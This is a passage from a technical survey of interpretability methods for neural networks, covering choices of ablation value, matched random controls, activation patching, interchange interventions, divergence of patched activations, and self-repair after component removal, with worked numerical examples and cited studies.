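Optimal ablation requires a separate search for every component, so most researchers still choose between the mean and zero. The main objection to zero is that it is arbitrary, because nothing in training makes it a component's neutral value unless components were sometimes set to zero during training, as in dropout.

Setting the constant unit h3 in the toy network to zero made it look vital, but setting it to its mean would have made it look irrelevant. The same happens in the earlier formula if the 5 is the output of a second component b on every input, which makes the logit 2(a − b). Setting b to zero makes the logit 8 or 12, so the model predicts positive for every input and the gap is about 3.9 nats. Setting b to its mean changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the model needs b's output but b carries no information about the input. LLaMA2-7B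 also depends on nearly constant values, the massive activations that Sun and colleagues set to zero.

García-Carrasco and colleagues note that zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it from the model, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a stored constant. They cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs to complete acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and accuracy was still 100%. The remaining model had two attention heads and all the blocks of neurons. Their explanation is that zeroing a component often pushes later components off-distribution, which makes unneeded components look necessary.

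Mean ablation can discard components that other methods identify as important. When García-Carrasco and colleagues applied it to the IOI task and removed only heads, the reduced model kept 57% of the heads in the hand-built circuit and still solved every test prompt. They suggest that the model needed only the average output of some of the removed circuit heads, rather than their responses to each input.

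In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) argue for setting a removed attention head's output to zero. They studied heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length. They write a head's output as μ + δ(x), a constant plus a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), so it cannot show what happens when the head is switched off completely. It also needs reference inputs that resemble the test inputs, and long solutions to mathematics problems differ too much in length and content for a meaningful average. In a pilot on AMC mathematics competition problems, mean ablation lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50 for both of the head groups they compared, and they concluded that it distinguished between the groups too weakly to be useful.

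But the two groups may have mattered equally, and finding a difference does not make a method better. Zero ablation can also break a model altogether, which probably happened in this study. When Park and colleagues zeroed heads associated with trivia questions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its scores on all four benchmarks fell to exactly 0. One benchmark, GPQA, is multiple-choice, so a model that still gave answers would have got some right by luck. The drop is therefore weak evidence about those heads' role in reasoning. Park and colleagues treat a large effect only as evidence that the model fails under complete removal.

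The least harmful constant also varies between models. Pochinkov and colleagues removed random halves of the attention neurons in four models, replacing each neuron's activation with zero, its mean or its most common value, which they call its peak. In Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with the peak, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. In an image model, the three constants had indistinguishable effects. Resampling usually did the most harm, and it lowered Mistral's accuracy to between 18% and 27%. However, they took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, which are much more unusual inputs than another prompt for the same task.

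### When conclusions survive a change of method

Several recent studies repeated their ablations with a second or third replacement. The main conclusion usually held when the researchers removed a small set of components and compared the damage between tasks.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The score fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, while performance on general tasks fell by 1 point with either. Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). For each of 46 tasks, they replaced the activations of the most important 0.1% of neurons with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell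 by 25.9% on average on other tasks of the same kind, such as other tests of social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. They report similar results with mean and zero ablation.

The choice of replacement affects the size of an effect more than its direction. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first layer's block of neurons was the most important group for recalling facts in GPT-2 small, whether the researchers replaced its values with zero, the mean or values from another prompt, but the size of the measured effects varied with the replacement.

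When mean activations are close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention, so agreement between their results is weak evidence of robustness. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in accuracy when each method is used to remove the 1% of units most involved in various points of grammar. The drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose mean activations were only about 0.0001 or less. In GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

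The choice of replacement affects conclusions much more when the researcher keeps a few components and replaces all the others, which is the usual test of whether a circuit is sufficient. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports both kinds of test. When the researchers replaced only the components they had identified, the results with zero, the mean and resampling were within seven points of one another. When they kept those components and replaced the rest, the model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. A researcher who used only zero would have thought the circuit far more complete than the other two methods suggest.

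This fragility is unsurprising because the spoofing from hundreds of replaced components can add up. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits with 1,000 connections under each ablation method. The best circuit's loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The choice of method also changed how the hand-built circuit compared with the best ones they found. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower under optimal ablation, while even smaller circuits had losses about 85% lower under the other methods.

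The replacement can also change which method of finding important components looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared such methods, scoring each by keeping the components it ranked highest and intervening on all the others. Gradient-based methods did well when the intervention swapped in activations from another prompt, but much worse when it set activations to zero.

### Random controls of matched size

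Even a good replacement disturbs the model, so researchers need to compare the damage from a removal with the damage from removing other components as a control. The control can match the original removal in the number of components removed or in the size of the change to the activations.

Huang compared removing five chosen heads with removing the same number of random heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words, and Huang measured the log-probability of the right word. Huang used half of the 200 prompts to find the five heads whose removal lowered it most, and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats. Removing five random heads lowered it by 0.029 on average, and removing random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones lowered it by 0.051. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind lowered it as much as the chosen heads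 did.

This result shows that the five heads matter more than most, but they may matter for every task. Huang therefore compared how much removing them harmed copying and simple addition. The comparison used the log-probability of the right answer because GPT-2 small gets none of the additions right, so its accuracy could not fall. Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.139 nats more on copying than on addition. About 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large, and this rose to 27% in a repeat with 500 prompts. There is therefore no good evidence that these heads are specific to copying.

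Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same problem in five newer models. Their control is a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and blocks of neurons. They define the necessity of a circuit as

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Most circuits made of whole heads and blocks passed this test. But with one of two common search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. These conclusions also held when the removed components were replaced with the mean instead of zero. Another task's circuit is a stricter control than a random set because it also contains components that every task needs.

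Random sets can differ greatly from one another, so a handful is not enough. In the syntax study, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.9% on average, and mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.8%. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) matched random heads in a model that processes images and text, first by layer and then also by how much each head attended to the image. The second match is stricter, but its random sets varied just as widely. One group of heads beat all 20 sets matched on both criteria, but not all 20 sets matched on layer alone.

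#### Matching the size of the change

How far an ablation moves the activations also depends on the component and the method. If a component's activation has mean μ and total variance V, the average squared size of the change is V for mean ablation, 2V for resampling and V + ‖μ‖² for zero ablation. The typical (root-mean-square) change is therefore √2 times as large for resampling as for mean ablation, and the three methods can be seen as different amounts of the same disturbance. In the example with 4 and 6, the typical change is 1 for mean ablation, 1.4 for resampling and 5.1 for zero ablation.

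Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control for mean ablation. They shuffled the coordinates of the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output. The shuffled change has the same size and enters the network at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. They tested the control on 50,000 photographs with MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks.

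In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The average difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Without this control, a researcher might have attributed the differences between blocks to what each block computes, when they mostly reflect how sensitive the network is at each place.

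The shuffled control can detect real effects. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, removing a layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. Content also mattered in MambaVision when Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks together. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for the shuffled versions. But shuffling can do unusual harm when it moves a large value into a coordinate that is normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that keeps every coordinate's size and flips the signs of about half, and in MambaVision it gave the same overall result. They also averaged over ten shuffles. For one block of another classifier, the difference between the real and shuffled changes was 1.65 points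 with a single shuffle but 0.32 with ten.

### A rule for choosing and reporting

The replacement should depend on the claim being tested. A researcher who wants to delete a component to make a model smaller should set its output to zero, which has the same effect as deletion. Optimal ablation most directly measures whether the model needs information the component computes. The mean can substitute for optimal ablation, with less computation, when the reference inputs closely resemble the test inputs, and resampling is a useful check on the mean when activations cluster around several values. Counterfactual ablation is best for a claim about one distinction, such as which name a head copies, if the researcher can write prompts that differ only in that respect.

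Researchers should report the replacement value, the data and token positions it came from, and where in the computation they inserted it. They should report the change in loss or log-probability as well as accuracy, along with the spread across many matched random controls. They should also repeat the main result with a second, substantially different replacement. A test that keeps only a circuit should never rely on one replacement. If zero ablation greatly harms the model's performance and optimal ablation barely changes it, the researcher can report that deleting the component breaks the model, but not that the model needs the component's information about the input.

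## Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching swaps activations between inputs, as counterfactual ablation does, but in either direction, to find where a model processes a particular detail of its input. The results depend on the prompts, the direction of the swap and the measure of success. A patch can also produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never uses without the patch.

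### From two prompts to a score

A patching experiment needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The researcher stores the model's activations on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", records its output on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and then repeats the second run with one component's clean activation in place of the corrupted one. The score is the fraction of the behaviour that the swap restores:

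fraction = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch, the fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest.

The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to trace how the model handles the landmark. Pairing the first prompt with its Italian translation traces how the model handles the language instead. Patching will not detect a component that does the same work on both prompts, even if that component is essential. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) formalizes this dependence by treating a patching result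 as an average over a chosen population of tests. The result provides no information about other prompts.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the word vectors of its subject, a method often called causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. When they patched blocks of neurons in GPT-2 XL to locate factual recall, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping did. Their results on the IOI task, in which the model must pick the right name, suggest one reason. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it 58% of their attention. After noise, they gave 26% to one of the two names and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information,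 so Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever possible.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim, about what a component represents. Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them and storing the result at one site. The researcher runs the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the site's activation with the one from a source input, 4 + 5 + 6. If the claim is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The test is demanding because neither input gives 12 on its own.

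Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the prediction is right. *PLOT* (2026) defines it in terms equivalent to these:

IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b; z ← z(s)) = H(b; Z ← Z(s))

N is the network and z is the site. H is the proposed causal model, a simple program with named variables. Z is the variable that the site supposedly holds.

A network can give correct answers without following the proposed steps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. The four combinations make 16 ordered pairs, and the causal model has two variables, so there are 32 possible swaps, of which six gave the wrong output.

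IIA also needs a baseline. If a variable has two equally common values, half of all random pairs share a value, and swapping activations within those pairs should leave the output unchanged. A site with no effect on the output would therefore score at least 50%. Researchers should report results separately for pairs where the answer should change, as the audit of neuron descriptions did when it counted how often a swap produced the other prompt's answer.

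### Why the direction of the swap matters

Noising patches a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary, and denoising does the reverse to test whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that each test can miss components that the other finds. In both circuits, components A and B are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the model shows the behaviour when a third component, C, is 1.

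| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour fails | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing returns |
| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing changes | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour returns |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who only denoises will miss both inputs of the AND circuit, and one who only noises will miss both inputs of the OR circuit. Patching components in pairs would find them, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads already make 10,296 pairs.

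Denoising also favours late components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps. In the extreme case, restoring the final state of the last token's residual stream always restores the answer completely but doesn't show how the model computed it.

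When both prompts are ordinary inputs, the choice of which one to call clean is arbitrary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, switches from noising to denoising by exchanging the preferred and dispreferred answers. A swap that noises the answer "Paris" also denoises "Rome". In the AND circuit, setting A to 0 makes C equal 0, so the same patch shows that A = 1 is necessary for C = 1 and that A = 0 is sufficient for C = 0.

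Even successful noising shows necessity only in a limited sense, because spoofing may cause part of the damage. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) swaps activations in both directions between safe and unsafe inputs to models that read images and text, but notes that proving necessity would require further interventions. Patching a component can flip a decision that ablating the same component leaves unchanged, for reasons the next section explains.

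### How the metric changes the ranking

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits also roughly add up, but their effects on probabilities do not. If a model is choosing between two answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 5 to 7 adds only about half a percentage point. Measured by probability, a component can therefore look important or useless depending on what the rest of the model contributes.

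The choice of metric could change which tokens seemed to matter more when Zhang and Nanda patched blocks of neurons in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time. They divided the total effect at the last token of the subject (such as "Tower") by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. When they corrupted the input with noise, this ratio was 1.74 for probability but 0.77 for logit difference. When they swapped words instead, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so both metrics ranked the last token higher.

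Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Attention head 11.10 in GPT-2 small is one such component on the IOI task. After a name swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of at least 0.027. Patching head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so they detected the head only when they used logit difference.

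Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most, but it has a serious flaw. A patch that simply breaks the model can look like a partial success, because the model usually favours the wrong answer on a corrupted prompt. If the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, a patch that makes the model indifferent between the answers gives a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5. Checking the log-probability of each answer separately would expose this, because the right answer would not have become more likely.

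Accuracy changes only when a patch affects the model enough to change its answer. If three components each supply a third of the evidence for an answer, patching any one of them may leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when searching for components one at a time, but it is more useful for testing whether the model still answers correctly when a complete circuit is evaluated.

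### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a unit vector, the patched activation is

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·v)v

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that a patch along a direction can have exactly the predicted effect even though the model does not use that direction. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The output does not depend on h1, so h1 is causally disconnected. h2 is dormant because it is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

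Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions and leaves out h3. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source, so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The projection of this difference onto v is 4/√2. All of it comes from h1.
3. Multiplying by v gives a change of (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1).
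4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h3.

The correlation with the input comes from the disconnected direction, and the effect on the output comes from the dormant direction. Patching either direction alone would not change the output.

The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, the model partly relies on which of the two names came first. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries this information. DAS, which comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the predicted outputs. They applied DAS to layer 8's block of neurons, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and to the residual stream after that layer. They then patched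 between prompts with the names in opposite orders.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

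A reduction of more than 100% means that the model came to favour the other name on average. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. Taking out the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions removed most of the direction's effect. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that three heads known to copy the name cannot read that part of the direction, and taking it out made little difference.

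#### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can also lead researchers to reject a direction that the network uses. In the toy network, only the part of a direction that lies along (0, 2, 1) affects the output. For h3 this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with all of h3 moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with this part moves it only to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

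This result holds only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output reaches 5 and h3 passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because its connected part also lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' wider point. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the block can affect the residual stream in hundreds of directions.

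Wu and colleagues also consider flipping only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since they have seen IIAs of around 85% in other work. They note that a 50% reduction in logit difference may mean only that a probability fell from 50.5% to 50.25%. That warning is fair, but the average logit difference here was about 3.5, so the reduction was substantial. A second experiment, on factual recall, is easier to criticize because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than produce one answer. They did test the IOI directions on new names and sentences.

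A disagreement about interpretation remains. The block could contain two signals that normally cancel, and patching one direction would then separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, partly because DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the block's weights with random ones. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main pattern, with an IIA of about 4% in the block and 70% in the residual stream. Researchers who use DAS should therefore prefer the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position. They should also compare any direction inside a component with a patch of the whole component.

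### How far patched activations stray

The patched activation (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution because h2 is never 2 on natural inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is common even when both activations in a swap are natural. Suppose the activations for a class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Enough swaps of coordinates will produce a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

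Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence produced by three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and applying a version of DAS. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from one another.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computations. For example, if a layer uses only the sign of a number, an unusual size makes no difference. But a change that cancels out by the end of the network could still mislead a researcher who wants to explain an intermediate layer.

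Grant and colleagues illustrate harmful divergence with a small network whose inputs belong to class A or B. One hidden unit computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's output to 0.5. The network then outputs "A" entirely because of this unit. The experiment appears to confirm that the network distinguishes the classes along this direction, but the unit plays no part in its decisions on natural inputs. In an extended version with a third possible output, "C", the same patch produces "A" in some contexts and "C" in others, so a researcher who tested too few contexts would miss the side effect.

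To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that should have the same variable values. In a synthetic task, the penalty lowered their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. Alignments with less divergence also transferred better to classes left out of training. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. However, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the penalty does not target the harmful part of the divergence. That study adds hidden pathways to real models so that researchers know which interventions are misleading and can score methods for detecting them.

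Researchers can measure how far patched activations diverge from natural ones, but some measures are insensitive. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length. The lengths were within the usual range, but 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. When natural activations are this similar, a better check is to divide the change along each direction by the natural spread along it. Even a small change then stands out along a dormant direction, where natural activations hardly vary.

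### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching locates where a model stores a fact, that should also be a good place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For each fact and layer, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored five adjacent blocks of neurons. They then used the editing method ROME to change one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

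A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero in most layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in which a relationship could appear. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer on a noised prompt, the task most like causal tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

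Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activations carry information about the fact, while editing shows where a change in weights can override it. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for such overrides. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. Someone who only wants to change the answer can ignore this, but a successful edit cannot confirm where the fact was stored.

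### What "causal" means after a patch

Mueller and colleagues trace the usual meaning of "causal" in interpretability to the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's 1973 account, E depends causally on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred otherwise. Denoising roughly tests the first condition and noising the second. In the toy network, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has a causal effect in this sense, since setting the activation to (3, 2, 1) produces the output 5. But the network never reaches that state on its own, so the effect does not explain any of its natural outputs.

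A successful patch by itself supports only the claim that setting a component to a particular value changes the answer on the tested pairs of prompts. To claim that the model normally uses the component, a researcher also needs evidence that the patched state resembles natural ones and acts through pathways that are active without the patch. Claiming that the component stores the information requires further evidence, because a component can pass on a fact that the model retrieved elsewhere.

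## When other components compensate for a removal

An ablation changes the input of every later component that reads from the ablated one. These components may respond in ways that offset part of the damage, which researchers call compensation or self-repair. A researcher who measures only the output may then conclude that an important component does nothing. The monkeys that Jeurissen and colleagues studied needed a few hundred trials to recover, but a language model's weights stay fixed during a test, so any compensation happens within a single run.

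### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is the part of a token's logit that comes straight from the component's output. Researchers calculate it from that output and the model's output weights for the token, holding fixed the normalisation factor that divides the final residual stream. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when the model recomputes everything after the component.

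If nothing later responds to an ablation, the logit changes by exactly the direct effect that the component lost. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore measure compensation as the difference:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and its replacement contributes nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a head that normally helps would mean the ablation had also damaged later components.

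Removing a component can have a small total effect for several reasons. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate two with a network that outputs y = x + f, where x copies the input u and f is a later component that can read both x and u. If f = −x, then f cancels x and the output is always 0. If f is 0 while x works and u when x fails, then f is a backup and the output is always u. Removing x changes the output in neither case, although its direct effect is u in both. The removal takes f from −u to 0 in the first case and from 0 to u in the second, so researchers need to record what later components contribute before and after a removal to tell the two apart.

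A small direct effect can also be misleading, because an early component may affect the output only by supplying information to later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the output.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered compensation in GPT-2 small while studying the IOI task. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Other heads, called backup name movers, contribute more when the name movers are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three name movers changes the right name's normal 2.57-logit lead over the wrong one by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

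Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation, because setting activations to zero during training teaches a network to work with parts missing. But McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with activations from 15 other prompts, and recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token.

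For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation may also break later layers. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 increased the contribution of attention in layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect.

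Increased attention was only part of the response. Late blocks of neurons often lower the logit of the preferred token, and removing an attention layer that had raised this logit made them lower it less. For layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the lost direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of that response came from the blocks of neurons. At middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may contribute in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes damages components by accident and so rewards robustness, but they did not test this.

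### Normalisation, neurons and noise

Self-repair might be limited to whole layers and factual prompts, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They resampled each head's output and examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was greatest. Self-repair followed the ablation of many heads in later layers, in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, later components overcompensated and the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

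One source of self-repair is the normalisation factor, which is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector. If S is the factor before the ablation, S′ the factor after it, and no other component responds, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the other components' combined output shortens the vector, so S′ is smaller than S and every remaining contribution grows. If the correct token's logit is 10, the head's lost direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the normalisation factor offsets 38% of the loss, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

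Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, which has nothing after it except normalisation. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the normalisation factor shrank in 91% of cases when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean and 100% when they set it to zero. Across models, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this average as a rough indication, since they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because some raw ratios were extreme.

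Some neurons also compensate for a head's removal because they no longer cancel part of its output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated most differed between prompts. Picking them after the ablation also exaggerates their role, because many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and their changes largely cancelled out.

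Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation for backup heads. An earlier component may write a signal that a name should be copied, and the first head that can copy it may also write a signal that the copying is done. If that head is removed, the second signal would be missing, so a later head would copy the name. Backup name movers do copy names in some ordinary text, which fits this idea. However, heads for some very common operations, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

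### A switch or a constant opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the compensating components always oppose the ablated component in proportion to its signal, and that the ablation only removes this opposition.

In a simplified example, component A adds 3 logits to the right answer and a later component B subtracts 1, for a total of 2. When a researcher removes A, B adds 1 instead, so the total drops only to 1, although A's direct effect was 3. B might change its output only when A fails, or its output might vary linearly with A's signal. The researcher can distinguish these explanations by removing half of A's signal, but not by removing all of it.

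| Share of A's signal left | A | B if linear | Total if linear | B if an untripped switch | Total with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | +1 | 1 | +1 (tripped) | 1 |

The answer affects how to interpret the small total effect. If B is linear, it subtracts two thirds of a logit for each logit that A adds, so A's net influence is a third of its direct effect. If B is a switch, A has its full influence until the switch trips, but removing A completely doesn't reveal this.

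#### The dose axis

To vary a component's signal gradually, Ahmad and colleagues pair each prompt x with a prompt x′ that has the opposite answer. Let a(x) and a(x′) be the component's values on the two prompts, m their average and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the component to any value v while the model reads x gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component at its normal value. At 0 the component no longer distinguishes the two answers, and at −1 it has its value from the opposite prompt, as in ordinary patching. Below −1, the intervention exaggerates the opposite signal.

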